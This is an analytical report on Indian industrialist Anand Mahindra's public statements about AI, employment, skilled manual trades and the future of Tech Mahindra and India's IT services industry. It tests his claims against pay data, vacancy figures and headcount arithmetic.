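# Anand Mahindra on AI, jobs and the future of work

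## Who Anand Mahindra is and what he has said about AI and work

Anand Mahindra is an Indian industrialist who chairs the Mahindra Group, a conglomerate with businesses in vehicles, farm equipment, finance, property, logistics and software. He is also non-executive chairman of two of its companies, Mahindra & Mahindra and Tech Mahindra, which means he leads their boards and speaks to shareholders while chief executives run the companies. Mahindra & Mahindra makes vehicles and tractors. Tech Mahindra provides IT services, building, running and maintaining software and business processes for other companies. Its chief executive has been Mohit Joshi since December 2023. Many Indians know Mahindra best from the social network X, where he has over 11 million followers, according to TelecomTalk's *What They Said*, a collection of his statements on AI.

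In those statements, Mahindra mainly argues that AI will raise the value of skilled manual work and that it will change India's IT services industry without diminishing its role.

### The companies and their interest in the answer

Tech Mahindra grew out of a joint venture that British Telecom proposed to the Mahindra Group in 1986, and telecom companies are still its largest group of clients. It had 152,400 employees and revenue of $6.6 billion, three quarters of it from the Americas and Europe, according to its *Integrated Annual Report 2022-23* (2023). Its employees write and test software, modernise networks and staff call centres. The whole Mahindra Group employed about 260,000 people at the time, so nearly three in five worked in IT services, and the mechanics and machinists whom its chairman praises were a minority.

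Mahindra told shareholders in July 2026 that nearly every new Tech Mahindra deal or renewal now includes some AI component (Tech Mahindra, 2026). The company gains when clients believe they need an outside firm to make AI work, and loses if they decide that AI lets them manage alone. It bills largely for time and materials or at a fixed price per project. When AI cuts the hours a project takes, the company loses revenue on the first kind of contract but keeps the savings on the second, at least until the client negotiates a lower price. It can therefore prosper from AI while employing fewer people, and Mahindra named automation at the same meeting as one of the ways to raise margins.

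Mahindra & Mahindra's interest is in recruiting workers. *Anand Mahindra Tells Graduates to Pair Adaptability with 'Deeply Human' Skills* (Abidi, 2026) reports that Indian carmakers complain of skill shortages in electric powertrains, advanced manufacturing and vehicles that run on software, and that several have paid for their own training centres. Praise for skilled manual trades helps a manufacturer find applicants. But if those trades come to pay as well as Mahindra predicts, his companies will have to pay higher wages, so this part of his case does not entirely serve their interests.

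He is also Chancellor of Mahindra University in Hyderabad, which the Mahindra Group founded, and chairs the board of governors of the Young India Skills University, a vocational institution in the state of Telangana.

### His remarks from 2018 to 2026

The main dated remarks are these:

- August 2018: he took employees' questions about automation in a chat that the company published, Mahindra Group's *Future-ready* (2018).
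- July 2023: he told Tech Mahindra's annual general meeting (AGM), at which a chairman addresses shareholders and answers their questions, that the company was retraining its staff, according to the transcript from Tech Mahindra (2023).
- January 2024: he was "not at all gloomy" about AI taking over from humans, he told an investors' meeting in Chennai, as The Federal reported in *AI can collect data, never capture human experience* (2024).
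- June 2024: he called technology a "golden thread" that AI could strengthen, in a shareholder letter that Daily Excelsior covered in *Technology a golden thread that binds enterprise’ work to future world*.
- July 2024: he predicted a gap between firms that use AI well and firms that do not, according to the AGM transcript from Tech Mahindra (2024).
- July 2025: AI had not weakened demand for IT services, he told the next AGM, in the transcript from Tech Mahindra (2025).
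- November 2025: he wrote on X that a scarcity of skilled trades was a bigger crisis than the feared loss of office jobs, in a post that TelecomTalk reproduced.
- December 2025: he told a summit in Telangana that the human touch would gain value as the world became more digital.
- December 2025: he told employees in a New Year message that AI could turn blue-collar work "into gold".
- July 2026: the role of IT services "will not diminish", he told Tech Mahindra's shareholders.
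- August 2026: he told graduates that ethics and compassion would stay human.
- November 2026: he wrote on X that India might have "a compelling AI opportunity of its own", as Rediff reported in *Anand Mahindra Sees India's Compelling AI Opportunity* (2026).

The 2018 chat took place at the group's head office, and employees chose the questions. More than four years before ChatGPT, they asked Mahindra how and where "people power" would be most useful in an age of automation and bots, according to the reprint in SightsIn Plus' *Future-ready* (2018). In its introduction to the published chat, the company forecast "newer business and job opportunities powered by humans and technologies", but this is weak evidence of what Mahindra himself expected.

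His letter in the 2023 annual report touched on jobs but did not discuss AI. In it, he mourned Keshub Mahindra, the group's chairman emeritus, who had died that April. He wrote that whenever he briefed Keshub on a new initiative, the first question would be "Are we saving jobs? Are we being humane?"

At the AGM that July, he spoke of slower demand for IT services, a staff of about 150,000 and the company's spending on reskilling (training existing workers for different tasks or roles). Shareholders asked what AI and ChatGPT would do to the business. The transcript includes their questions and a note that the chairman responded, but omits his replies. A year later he told shareholders that he had spoken to them in 2023 about the "Magic of AI". The phrase does not appear in the 2023 transcript, which condenses parts of the meeting, and his recollection is the only source for it.

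He went further at the 2024 AGM, saying that as understanding of AI matured, a difference would emerge "between those firms that leverage AI well and those that don't". He compared this with earlier experience of computers, the web and blockchain. His example of using AI well was Project Indus, Tech Mahindra's language model for Indian languages. He said the company had built it in under a year, after prominent figures in AI predicted that Indian companies could never match Western models in their own languages. His prediction about firms doesn't indicate whether employment will rise or fall, since a firm may pull ahead of its rivals by hiring more people or by needing fewer.

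Mahindra spoke more directly about work in his Chennai speech. He had asked ChatGPT to draft his keynote on why companies should invest in the state of Tamil Nadu. It competently listed reasons such as ports, schools and skilled labour, but he found that it conveyed nothing of the experience of being there. He concluded that AI would become "a companion to creative minds", not their master. He also noted that people have always feared new technology. According to CIOTechOutlook's *AI Will Become Companion To Creative Process* (2024), he gave the example of Socrates, who disapproved of writing because he thought it would harm memory. One draft from an early chatbot is weak evidence for a forecast about creative work, and Mahindra was not uniformly optimistic about AI even then. The Federal recalled his earlier warnings of a "scary" future of fake images and news.

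### The address to graduates in August 2026

Mahindra's fullest recent statement on careers is his speech at Mahindra University's fifth convocation. The university awarded degrees to 1,309 students, according to Telangana Today's *Mahindra University awards degrees to 1,309 graduates* (2026), and opened an engineering and skills training centre at the event with money from the motorcycle maker Bajaj Auto.

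He began by saying that the graduates, most of them about 22, had already lived through a pandemic, wars, visible climate change, and AI systems doing tasks that people had thought only humans could do. He told them that the old career templates of doctor, lawyer, engineer, civil servant and MBA no longer held, and that new jobs were appearing as quickly as old ones disappeared. He compared the class to the X-Men, the comic-book mutants whose powers set them apart, and said extreme conditions had made the graduates comfortable with ambiguity and constant change, and fluent in "collaborating with machines". He also cited the Hindu monk Swami Vivekananda's teaching that "all power is within you". According to Abidi, he concluded that the generation's advantage was its ability both to evolve outwardly and to awaken inwardly.

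The news agency ANI's *Anand Mahindra: AI Can't Replace Ethics, Compassion, and Purpose* (2026) gave more space to the moral half of the speech. Mahindra said that AI would transform the world but that machines could not replace ethics, compassion, curiosity, humility and a sense of purpose. He warned that technical proficiency alone would not be enough, and said moral judgement and the ability to serve larger causes would "remain uniquely human strengths". He saw no need to choose between technology and traditional wisdom, and wanted leaders who kept adapting while holding to lasting values.

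Only one of these remarks concerns how many people will have work, the one about new jobs appearing as quickly as old ones disappear. Taken literally, it means that the total number of jobs will hold steady. Abidi paraphrases the remark without giving figures, and ANI's account omits it, so it is of limited use as a forecast. Even if it is right, many workers could be worse off, because the new jobs may pay less than the old ones or go to other people in other cities. Mahindra did not say who would get the new jobs, or whether employers would keep hiring for the entry-level jobs where new graduates usually start.

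The list of human qualities does not show that people who have them will keep their jobs or earn more. Employers pay extra for a quality when the work requires it and few applicants have it. Even if machines never acquire compassion or humility, these qualities could still fail to raise anyone's salary. AI could also take over most of the tasks in a job without having any of these qualities.

Mahindra has also changed his view of what only people can offer. In January 2024 he said it was lived experience, and called AI "a very superficial collector of data". By July 2025 he was describing AI as a "brilliant child prodigy" in need of guidance. In August 2026 he acknowledged that AI was doing work once thought to be human, but said character still belonged to people. That claim is harder to test, because no benchmark or payroll record will show whether a machine has a sense of purpose.

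### Three questions in one

Mahindra often mixes three questions that can have different answers. The first is which tasks AI will take over. This depends on what the technology can do, and his claims about moral judgement or manual dexterity belong here. The second is whether an industry will stay important, as shown by its revenue and how much clients depend on it. The third is how many people will have work, and at what pay. Keshub Mahindra was asking this third kind of question when he asked about saving jobs.

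At the 2025 AGM, a shareholder asked whether AI would "replace us". Mahindra replied that the company's people were at the centre of the shift, that AI was redefining "the value we bring", and that it offered IT services companies a significant opportunity. Although the question was about people, most of his answer was about the industry, and he said nothing about the number of jobs.

Economists distinguish between substitution and complementarity. Substitution occurs when AI does a task that a worker used to do, which lowers demand for that worker's labour. Complementarity occurs when AI makes a worker more productive at the tasks they still do, which can raise demand and pay. A single tool can do both within one team. In *AI to reshape IT career ladder, promotions to hinge on skills*, a report on Tech Mahindra, Dhruvaraj (2026) described engineers who use AI to deliver work that previously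 required several people. The AI complements the engineers who stay on the project and substitutes for the colleagues who are no longer needed.

Which effect is larger depends on demand. The number of workers a company needs equals the volume of work divided by the output of each worker. Suppose a project that takes six engineers today takes two with AI, so output per engineer triples. If clients order the same amount of software as before, four of the six jobs go. If lower prices lead clients to order three times as much, all six remain, and if they order more than that, the company hires. If orders only double, the company needs four engineers, and its revenue still rises as long as prices fall by less than half. An industry can therefore grow in importance while employing a third fewer people.

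Pay depends on how many people can do the tasks that remain. Wages rise if those tasks are difficult and few people can do them, but may fall, even where the jobs survive, if AI makes the tasks easy enough for almost anyone.

### Posts, speeches and answers to shareholders

Mahindra's statements also differ in how much they reveal of his own opinion. His posts on X reveal the most, because he picks the subject, writes in the first person and doesn't need a company occasion to post. But he still writes partly as chairman. In the November 2026 post, he cited India's software talent, its expertise in systems integration and its large home market, and suggested that investors' renewed interest in Indian shares might last. He supported this with an analogy from Tech Mahindra's annual report, that smartphones created a platform and apps unlocked its potential. He had used much the same comparison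 in his AGM speech in July. In the post, as Rediff reported it, he did not mention the number of jobs.

Mahindra's prepared speeches combine his personal views with what he has to say as chairman. When he told the 2025 AGM "I like to think of AI as a brilliant child prodigy", the comparison presumably reflected his own view, but the passages around it promoted the company's strategy. The audience also matters, since investors want reassurance about growth, employees want reassurance about their jobs, and few speakers tell graduates that work will be scarce. It is safer to treat a claim as his conviction when he repeats it to several audiences over several years, as he does with the lasting value of human qualities.

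Mahindra's answers to shareholders are his least personal statements. They are good evidence of Tech Mahindra's official position but weak evidence of what he himself expects. In July 2026 he gave three shareholders nearly the same sentence on how much cash the company returns to its owners, and apologised to another for repeating himself. He switched from "I" to "the Company" when he discussed headcount. The transcript still has a note asking for someone's "inputs" beside one shareholder's request for a personal message from the chairman, which suggests that staff helped to prepare the replies.

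## His argument that AI will raise the value of skilled manual work

Mahindra made his case for manual work in three statements over about six weeks at the end of 2025: a post on X, a speech at a government summit in Telangana and a New Year message to his employees. He reached the same conclusion each time, but his reasons changed.

### Three statements

In the post of 17 November, which TelecomTalk reproduced, he wrote that fear for office jobs was distracting people from "a far bigger crisis", the scarcity of skilled trades. Citing a podcast interview with Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, he wrote that Ford had 5,000 unfilled mechanic jobs, many of them paying $120,000 a year, and that over a million essential jobs in plumbing, electrical work, trucking and factories were vacant across the United States. He blamed decades of steering young people towards degrees and desk jobs. Mahindra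 argued that AI could not replace the trades because they require judgement, dexterity, apprenticeship and experience. He added that Karl Marx had imagined workers rising through struggle, and never because they had become "too skilled, too scarce, and too essential to replace".

AI plays a small part in Mahindra's account. He attributes the shortage of skilled tradespeople to schools, parents and social prestige, and sees AI as a threat to other work but not to the trades.

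In his Telangana speech on 9 December, Mahindra said that as AI absorbed "the repetitive and the routine", value would shift to the skill of the hand, the craftsperson's intuition, the caregiver's empathy and the technician's persistence in solving problems. Nakhwa (2025), in *Anand Mahindra Calls Telangana’s New Blueprint ‘One of the Most Ambitious’*, also reported his remark that developed economies had "a surplus of managers" and "a shortage of makers". He said blue collar was "the new gold collar", his label for manual work that has become as well paid and respected as office work. He added that young Telanganans with the right training would be "indispensable despite AI".

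Three weeks later, Mahindra argued that AI itself would make skilled manual work more valuable. In a message to employees, covered in Business Today's *'Blue collar is the new gold collar'* (2025), he wrote that AI "can turn blue collar into gold" and that practical skills "accelerated by AI" would become premium assets. He described a technician who works confidently alongside AI, a machinist who understands digital tools and a craftsperson who uses data to sharpen intuition. He said their work could become as rewarding as traditional white-collar work, or more so.

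### Why scarcity and productivity can pull apart

The post and most of the speech rely on scarcity. If AI cannot do a mechanic's work and few people can, employers must outbid one another for mechanics. The premium lasts only while training is slow, machines cannot do the work and customers can afford the higher bill. But high pay attracts trainees. *Ford CEO has 5,000 open mechanic jobs with up to 6-figure salaries* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that enrolment in American vocational schools rose 16% in 2024. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI may also retrain as electricians, and those who don't retrain will have less money to hire one.

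In *Capital*, Marx argued that machinery throws people out of work, and that this "reserve army" of the unemployed competes for the remaining jobs and holds wages down. Scarcity can raise the value of skilled manual work, as Mahindra predicts, only if the people AI displaces stay out of the trades or demand for the trades grows fast enough to absorb them.

The New Year message relies on complementarity. If software helps a mechanic find a fault in ten minutes instead of an hour, the workshop earns more from each working day and can afford to pay the mechanic more. But it has little reason to raise pay if any other mechanic could do the same with the software. The number of jobs again depends on demand. If repairs get cheaper, some owners will fix a car they would otherwise have scrapped, but they won't pay for repairs their cars don't need.

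Higher productivity can even end the shortage of skilled workers. Suppose a workshop needs ten mechanics and can find only eight. If AI makes each of them 25% more productive, the eight can do the work of ten, and the workshop can stop bidding for more staff. AI guidance would also end the shortage if it let novices learn in one year what used to take five, because the supply of mechanics would increase.

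Mahindra favours mass training, which creates the same difficulty. Training several million people could end the shortage from which a single trainee would profit. India's Automotive Skills Development Council, the car industry's training body, has already trained over 500,000 learners, according to India Education Diary's *World Youth Skills Day* (2026). The government has set up 1,200 vocational skill labs in 600 schools, according to its press office, PIB. These trainees will earn a premium only if demand for their work grows as quickly as their numbers, which probably depends more on construction, manufacturing and household incomes than on AI.

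Mahindra compares skilled manual work with white-collar work, but technicians could catch up with programmers because programmers' pay falls. Technicians whose own pay stayed the same would be no better off.

### What Ford's $120,000 covers

Jalopnik's *Ford Is Having A Hard Time Filling Thousands Of $120,000 A Year* made clear that the 5,000 vacancies are at Ford's dealers, and most American dealers are separate businesses that set their own pay. Farley said the jobs pay $120,000 and take five years to learn, but *Ford Warns of Growing Shortage of Skilled Auto Mechanics* (Goytia, 2025), which quoted him, described that sum as the most that some dealers offer. Mahindra's phrase "many paying $120,000" was more careful than Farley's wording but still overstated the pay.

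The average mechanic earns about half of $120,000 a year. The Autopian cited data from the job site Indeed that put average base pay at $28.40 an hour, or about $59,000 for a full-time year, and almost exactly the same at Ford's dealers. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that $120,000 is nearly double the median American salary, so the average mechanic earns close to the median.

Mechanics who do earn six figures often owe it to the flat-rate system, which Carscoops likened to piecework. Each repair has a standard time, and the dealer pays for that time however long the work takes. Ted Hummel, a Ford technician who earns $160,000, can replace a transmission in about half of the ten hours Ford allows, so he earns roughly two hours' pay for each hour he spends on it. The system can also underpay mechanics. Motor1 reported complaints about a warranty repair that pays for about 0.6 hours, although the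 mechanic must first lift the cab off the truck, which takes at least a few hours. Some of the 5,000 jobs may therefore be unfilled because of how dealers pay, and better pay for warranty work might fill them sooner than a change in what society admires.

The national estimates are looser. In mid-2025 Farley put the shortage at 600,000 workers in factories and nearly 500,000 in construction, according to *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar* (Ma, 2025). By September he was citing shortages of roughly 400,000 technicians and a similar number of factory workers, Fortune (2025) reported. Official statistics showed 394,000 manufacturing openings that November. Even an accurate count of openings overstates a shortage, because employers always have some posts to fill as people retire or change jobs. For car technicians, Carscoops reported a shortfall of about 37,000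 trained people a year, against a government projection of 67,800 openings a year. These are annual figures and Farley's 400,000 is a total shortage, so they can't be compared directly, but a shortfall of 37,000 a year would take more than ten years to reach 400,000.

Experienced mechanics are probably hard to find. The evidence that their scarcity has made the trade lucrative is much weaker, and the evidence that AI contributed is weaker still.

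### Farley's forecasts and Summers's praise

Mahindra cited Farley's figure of a million vacancies in the trades when he argued that scarce tradespeople are a bigger crisis than lost office jobs, but he left out a forecast by Farley that weakens the argument. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in mid-2025, Farley predicted that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." If he is right, tens of millions of people will lose their work, and the vacancies could absorb only a small fraction of them. Ma's report of the speech gives no date or study for the forecast, so it is better treated as an executive's guess.

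Farley was less sure that AI would help manual workers. In October 2025, six weeks before Mahindra's post, he hoped it would but thought it was too early to tell. Paoli (2025), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley hopes AI will help blue-collar workers*, reported that he had doubts because past automation had taken jobs out of what he calls the "essential economy", meaning everything that people move, build or fix.

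Paoli also cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study relevant to the New Year message. It found that blue-collar workers used AI for about 4% of their working hours and saved about 1% of their time, or 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. Computer and mathematical workers used it for 11.7% of their hours and saved 2.5%. AI was then speeding up office work more than skilled manual work. The gap may close as tools for diagnosis and repair improve, but a 1% saving is far too small to make blue-collar work much more valuable.

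Farley had more confidence in demand from data centres, which Mahindra did not mention in any of the three statements. Data centres need electricians, plumbers and construction workers. The ALFA Institute estimated, in a report that Paoli cited, that $100 billion of investment in them could create up to half a million American jobs over five years. The need to house the computers is the most direct link between AI and tradespeople's pay, though much of the work will last only as long as the building boom.

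Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, called Farley's idea of the essential economy "a very good" concept because it includes fixing and moving things as well as making them, according to Ma (2025) in *Larry Summers praises Ford CEO Jim Farley’s concept of the essential economy*. He criticised people who "fetishize manufacturing". Mahindra's slogan about makers comes close to that, but his list in Telangana also included caregivers and repair technicians. Summers's distinction matters because factories have been a poor source of job growth. Manufacturing employed 38.9% of American workers at its peak in 1943 and 8% by the end of 2024, a decline that Ma attributed to productivity gains, automation, globalisation and a shift to services.

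### Automation in the factory

If AI absorbs repetitive, routine work, as Mahindra says, then many blue-collar jobs are at risk by his own reasoning. A car plant employs line workers who fit the same door seal several hundred times a shift, and electricians who repair the robots on that line and do something different every day. Automation can raise demand for the electricians while it removes the line workers' jobs. Gold-collar work, if it comes, may therefore go to a minority of today's blue-collar workers.

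Dexterity protects workers only while machines lack it. Industrial robots have welded and painted cars for decades, because a factory can deliver each part to the same spot in the same position. Repair is harder to automate, since every broken vehicle has its own rust, damage and earlier repairs. Developers of humanoid robots want to build machines that can do such work by moving and using tools in places built for people. If these robots become cheap and reliable, mechanics and plumbers will lose some of the protection that Mahindra described as permanent. His argument about judgement might still hold, but AI systems already make many judgements, such as diagnosing faults.

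Sunil Mathur, who runs Siemens India, shares Mahindra's optimism about factories. He expects AI to change manufacturing jobs but not eliminate them, as long as workers keep learning, according to Business Today's *AI won't kill factory jobs, but it will change every manufacturing role* (2026). Siemens sells factory automation, so he has a reason to reassure people about it.

The clearest example of AI limiting the need for staff at Mahindra's own companies is in customer service. A voice assistant arranges test drives and collects feedback for the car business, and Microsoft promotes the platform as a way to serve customers "without the need to scale human teams". This fits his view that AI will take over routine office tasks first, although talking to customers seems to require some of the human touch that he expects to become more valuable.

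The company's vehicles are changing too. It sold 55,000 electric SUVs in their first year, about a tenth of its range, according to Mahindra & Mahindra's *Sustainability Report for the Financial Year 2025-26* (2026). Technicians who understand batteries and software will have an advantage in servicing them. In his New Year message, Mahindra cited the group's tractor skill centres as part of its answer, NDTV's *Not A Threat* reported. He also asked managers to offer internships that turn "blue collar" roles into "gold collar" careers, according to Storyboard18. The sustainability report says a group programme reached 460,000 women with livelihood and training projects in the year to March 2026. Such totals measure a programme's reach, but testing his prediction at the plants would require knowing whether technicians' pay is catching up with engineers' pay and whether the workforce grows along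 with output.

### Does the argument hold in India?

Nearly all the evidence in Mahindra's post was American. A mechanic has to be where the car is, so a vacancy in Michigan does not raise wages in Hyderabad unless an Indian mechanic can get a visa to fill it.

India also has many educated people without work. In Telangana, one in four male graduates and one in two female graduates are unemployed, according to Azim Premji University's *State of Working India 2026*, as summarised in NewsMeter's *1 in 4 graduate men and 1 in 2 graduate women*. This supports part of Mahindra's case, since a degree clearly does not guarantee a desk job, but it does not show that a trade would have paid better. Unemployment figures count people who are looking for work, and a graduate with family support can afford to look for longer than a plumber's apprentice. Low unemployment among tradespeople might only mean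 that they have to accept whatever work there is.

Skilled manual work has to pay well to count as "gold-collar", and the signs from Telangana are discouraging. EY's *Integrating Skilling into Telangana's Education System* found that many of the state's young people end up in low-paid jobs. EY blamed courses that don't match what industry needs, weak help with finding jobs and high wage expectations. Better courses could fix the mismatch, but if employers are unwilling to pay what young people expect, scarcity has not yet given those workers much bargaining power.

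Demand from abroad is more promising, particularly for care workers. In July 2026 Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, noted strong demand for nurses around the world and proposed courses in German, Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. He also wanted the state's overseas recruitment agency to handle everything from training to passports and placement (IANS, *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy Proposes Skill University Innovation Centre*, 2026). Mahindra was referring to the same market when he spoke in Telangana of "a world hungry for skill" (*Anand Mahindra Speech At Telangana Rising Global Summit 2025*, 2025). Emigration could raise wages for those who leave and, by reducing the supply of workers, for those who stay. But it depends on ageing countries admitting foreign workers, a political decision that training in Hyderabad cannot secure.

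Mahindra's argument may be stronger on status. In November 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that students of industrial training institutes, India's main trade schools, deserve the same respect as those at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology. The New Indian Express' *'No one can take away livelihood of skilled people'* (2026) also reported his assurance that skilled people would keep their livelihoods despite AI. Respect may persuade more families to consider a trade, but more applicants would, other things being equal, lower its pay.

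### The demographic dividend and the "brain gain"

A country with a large share of working-age people can grow faster, a gain known as the demographic dividend, but only if those people find productive work. According to the World Bank, India will add more working-age people than any other country over the next decade. Mahindra told Mahindra & Mahindra's shareholders in 2024 that using this dividend would take "a broad-based effort" to create employment. He called on private companies to produce "an explosion of new jobs", Business Insider India reported, and said his own company planned to invest 370 billion rupees over three years.

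This goal is hard to reconcile with his argument from scarcity, because the dividend requires work for a very large number of people, while the premium in his November post goes to workers who are scarce. India could have both if demand for skilled work grew enormously, or if better tools made each worker much more productive and customers bought much more as prices fell. He addressed these conditions more directly in his 2024 speech, which emphasized investment and hiring, than in his later statements about AI.

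The "brain gain" in the New Year message concerns a different group of workers, the talented Indians who for decades left for the West. Mahindra argued that tighter visa rules and changes in Western education policy could now keep more of them at home, and that India could go from being the world's "back office" to its "think tank". He cited the growth of global capability centres, the offices in India where multinationals run their own technology and business operations, as evidence of foreign confidence. He said this was why he was putting his own time and money into Mahindra University.

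These are mostly desk jobs for graduates, the kind of work he had described a month earlier as overvalued. Closed borders also affect technicians differently. An engineer who can't move to California may do similar work for an American company in Bengaluru, but a nurse can't care for patients in Germany without moving there. When other countries turn away skilled workers, India gains only if its employers have suitable work for them.

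### Young India Skills University

Mahindra cites the Young India Skills University, whose board he chairs, as proof that he is "walking the talk". Telangana's legislature created the university in 2024 as a partnership between the state and private companies. A Tech Mahindra representative sits on the university's academic council, according to its *About YISU*.

Young India Skills University is still small, and accounts of its size conflict. *Empowering Youth through Skills* (Kamalakar and Kamala, 2025) reported that over 500 students had trained in 17 courses and that more than 82% had received job offers. Parwaz Radio's *Young India Skill University trains over 1,000 students in 2025* put the total at over 1,000 by December 2025. But Deccan Chronicle's *Major Win for Young India Skills University*, reporting on placements that the chief minister celebrated in May 2026, put enrolment since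 the university opened at 418. The higher totals may include short outreach programmes, such as those that reached 209 students in the towns of Manthani and Vikarabad.

Young India Skills University's best result so far came from a course in data centre management. Microsoft hired 11 of the 14 students at 700,000 rupees a year, or about 58,000 a month. These jobs are a good example of technical work created by the AI boom, but a class of 14 is weak evidence of what the next thousand graduates would earn. By contrast, 50 students in Manthani received job offers from Delivery.com and the quick-delivery companies Zepto and Blinkit, but the university's site does not state the roles or the pay.

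The courses on the university's home page mainly train hospital assistants, endoscopy technicians, pharmaceutical workers and airport cargo staff. None trains the mechanics, plumbers or electricians that Mahindra mentioned in his November post. The courses better match the Telangana speech, which praised caregivers and technicians, and the needs of the local employers who helped design them.

The university has operated from a temporary site in Hyderabad. The state had hoped to finish the first phase of a permanent campus by March 2026, but in October the chief minister was still telling officials to speed up construction, according to Prokerala's *Telangana CM orders expediting construction of Young India Skills University* (2026). *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy Celebrates YISU Students' Microsoft Placements* (2026) reported that the university has been adding engineering and science degrees.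 Telangana Today's opinion article *YISU and Telangana Polytechnic Education* (2026) urged the university to stick to its mandate and leave trade schools, polytechnics and engineering colleges to their separate roles. The new degrees may well help students find work, but they also suggest that the families and employers whom Mahindra hopes to win over to the trades still value degrees.

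## His argument that AI will not diminish Indian IT services

Many Indian families have valued an engineering degree mainly because it can lead to a job in IT services. At Tech Mahindra's last two AGMs, Mahindra argued that AI will not make the industry unnecessary. In 2025 he pointed to current demand, and in 2026 he explained why he expects demand to last.

### Steady demand and fewer calls

In July 2025 Mahindra told shareholders that AI had not led to "any flagging in the demand for IT services", according to the Tech Mahindra transcript. He gave no figures for demand. Tech Mahindra's revenue grew only 0.6% in the year to March 2026, adjusted for exchange rates, according to its *Transcript of the quarterly earnings meeting* (2026). He may still have been right about AI, since managers also blamed tariffs and wars for the slow year.

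At the same AGM, Mahindra said Tech Mahindra had achieved 80% automation for a European client and halved its call volume, and had halved an Australian bank's cost base. These results are good reasons to hire Tech Mahindra, but they are not reassuring about jobs. If the remaining calls take as long as before, half as many people can answer them, and the employer needs a second client of the same size to keep all the original staff busy. Fewer jobs would be lost if AI removed only the short, simple calls.

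### The argument of July 2026

A year later Mahindra began with "the elephant in the room", the prediction that AI "will kill IT services in India". He answered that the industry's role would change but not diminish, and would in many ways become more important.

His first reason was that every major technology cycle creates such anxieties. Tech Mahindra's managers had said in April that packaged business software, and later tools for building applications with little programming, each raised fears of falling revenue, but the industry kept growing. The comparison is imperfect because packaged software still needed programmers to install and adapt it, while AI agents can write and test code themselves, which is much of the work IT services companies sell.

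Mahindra then argued that AI is hard to deploy. Most large companies must follow complex regulations and have old systems, scattered data and "technology debt", the accumulated shortcuts that make old software hard to change. A bank that wants an AI agent to assess loan applications, for example, may have to connect it to a decades-old records system, decide which customer data it can read, and explain the agent's refusals to a regulator.

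He also expects some AI models to become more interchangeable. If rivals can all use equally good models, a company gains little by choosing one over another. Its "alpha" sets it apart. Investors use the term for returns above the market's, but Mahindra used it to mean a company's own data, workflows, judgement and knowledge of its field. He said IT services companies help to preserve that alpha through the platforms and workflows they build around the model.

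That last step is the weakest. A client's data and judgement may well matter more than its choice of model, but its own engineers, including those at its global capability centre in India, could connect the two. Mahindra told shareholders that he saw these centres as partners rather than competitors, but Atul Soneja, Tech Mahindra's chief operating officer, had said in April that the company competes with them in some areas. AI developers are also possible rivals. When an analyst asked Soneja whether their agents threatened Tech Mahindra's own, he replied that Tech Mahindra's advantage was knowing clients' industries and getting agents from different makers to work together.

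Interchangeable models could even hurt IT services companies. If several companies can connect the same models to a client's systems, the client can hire the cheapest one.

### Smartphones and the "ecosystem"

In a shareholder letter quoted in Business Today's *'AI isn't just..'* (2026), Mahindra compared AI to the smartphone, which became indispensable because of "the apps and experiences built on top of it". The comparison supports his view that much of AI's value will come from what people build on top of the models. But a small team can write an app that millions of people use, whereas an IT services company usually needs a team for each client. The comparison therefore also suggests that the industry would need fewer people for each dollar of revenue if its services became more like apps.

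In his X post of 10 November 2026, he extended the argument to the whole country. Business Standard's *India not a refuge but 'compelling' AI opportunity* (2026) reported that he acknowledged that India lacks the most advanced chips and leading language models, but noted that Stanford ranks it third in the world for AI "vibrancy". He wrote "It's the ecosystem, stupid!", adapting the American political slogan "It's the economy, stupid!", and argued that the real explosion of applications and company-wide use might still lie ahead. He had earlier remarked on the irony that investors were returning to India partly because they saw it as outside an overheated AI trade.

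The post was about the appeal of Indian shares, which can rise because companies earn more with fewer people. Investors also had not fully accepted his case for IT services. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, said in October the industry's shares were recovering but still down by more than 30% to 40%, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

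### Why headcount can fall in a growing industry

Mahindra's argument is about the industry's importance and doesn't establish how many people it will employ. If a company's revenue grows 5% in a year while its output per employee grows 20% and prices stay the same, it needs 1.05 ÷ 1.20 = 0.875 times as many employees, or 12.5% fewer. Revenue would have to grow 20% to keep everyone employed.

If prices fall by 10% and revenue still grows 5%, clients must be buying about 17% more work, and headcount falls by only about 3%. More of the company's employees keep their jobs because its clients, rather than its shareholders, get more of the savings.

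A fall of 12.5% would not necessarily require layoffs. Tech Mahindra lost 12.1% of its IT staff to attrition in the year to March 2026. By not replacing people who leave, the company could shrink by nearly 12.5% in a year without dismissing anyone. Layoff figures can therefore miss most of the jobs that AI removes.

### What he told shareholders about jobs

In July 2026, a shareholder asked why headcount had fallen and where it would stand in the current financial year. Mahindra did not explain the fall. He replied that the company was focused on "the right talent mix" and AI skills "rather than targeting a specific headcount number", and that as automation improved it would redeploy people to work such as AI, consulting, data and cloud computing.

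Another shareholder asked how Tech Mahindra would balance automation with workforce growth, and what measurable gains AI had brought. Mahindra called AI "an enabler, not a replacement for talent" and repeated the promise to redeploy workers, according to the Tech Mahindra transcript. He mentioned faster development but gave no productivity figure, although Soneja had said in April that AI alone had raised productivity in the company's programmes by 7%.

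Asked about AI skills, Mahindra said that 80% of employees had trained in AI-related technologies and 76% had AI certifications. Soneja had said that the certificates had four levels, from white belt to black belt, and that "training doesn't mean anything" without them. The 76% isn't broken down by level, so it doesn't show how many employees have got past the white belt.

The figures measure how many employees have taken the company's courses, which is some evidence of effort. They don't measure how many people now do AI work, whether their pay rose, or how many moved to a new role after AI took over their old tasks. The trained share can also rise because untrained people leave. If a company has trained 80 of its 100 employees and ten of the others quit, the share rises from 80% to 89%. A better measure of redeployment would be how many of the people whose tasks the company automates still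 work there a year later.

### Tech Mahindra's growth, profits and graduates

Tech Mahindra has become much more profitable although its revenue has barely changed. Revenue was $6.385 billion in the year to March 2026, slightly less than three years earlier. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rose from 6.1% in the year to March 2024 to 9.7% the next year and 12.6% the year after. It also cut graduate recruitment from about 6,000 to about 950 in one year.

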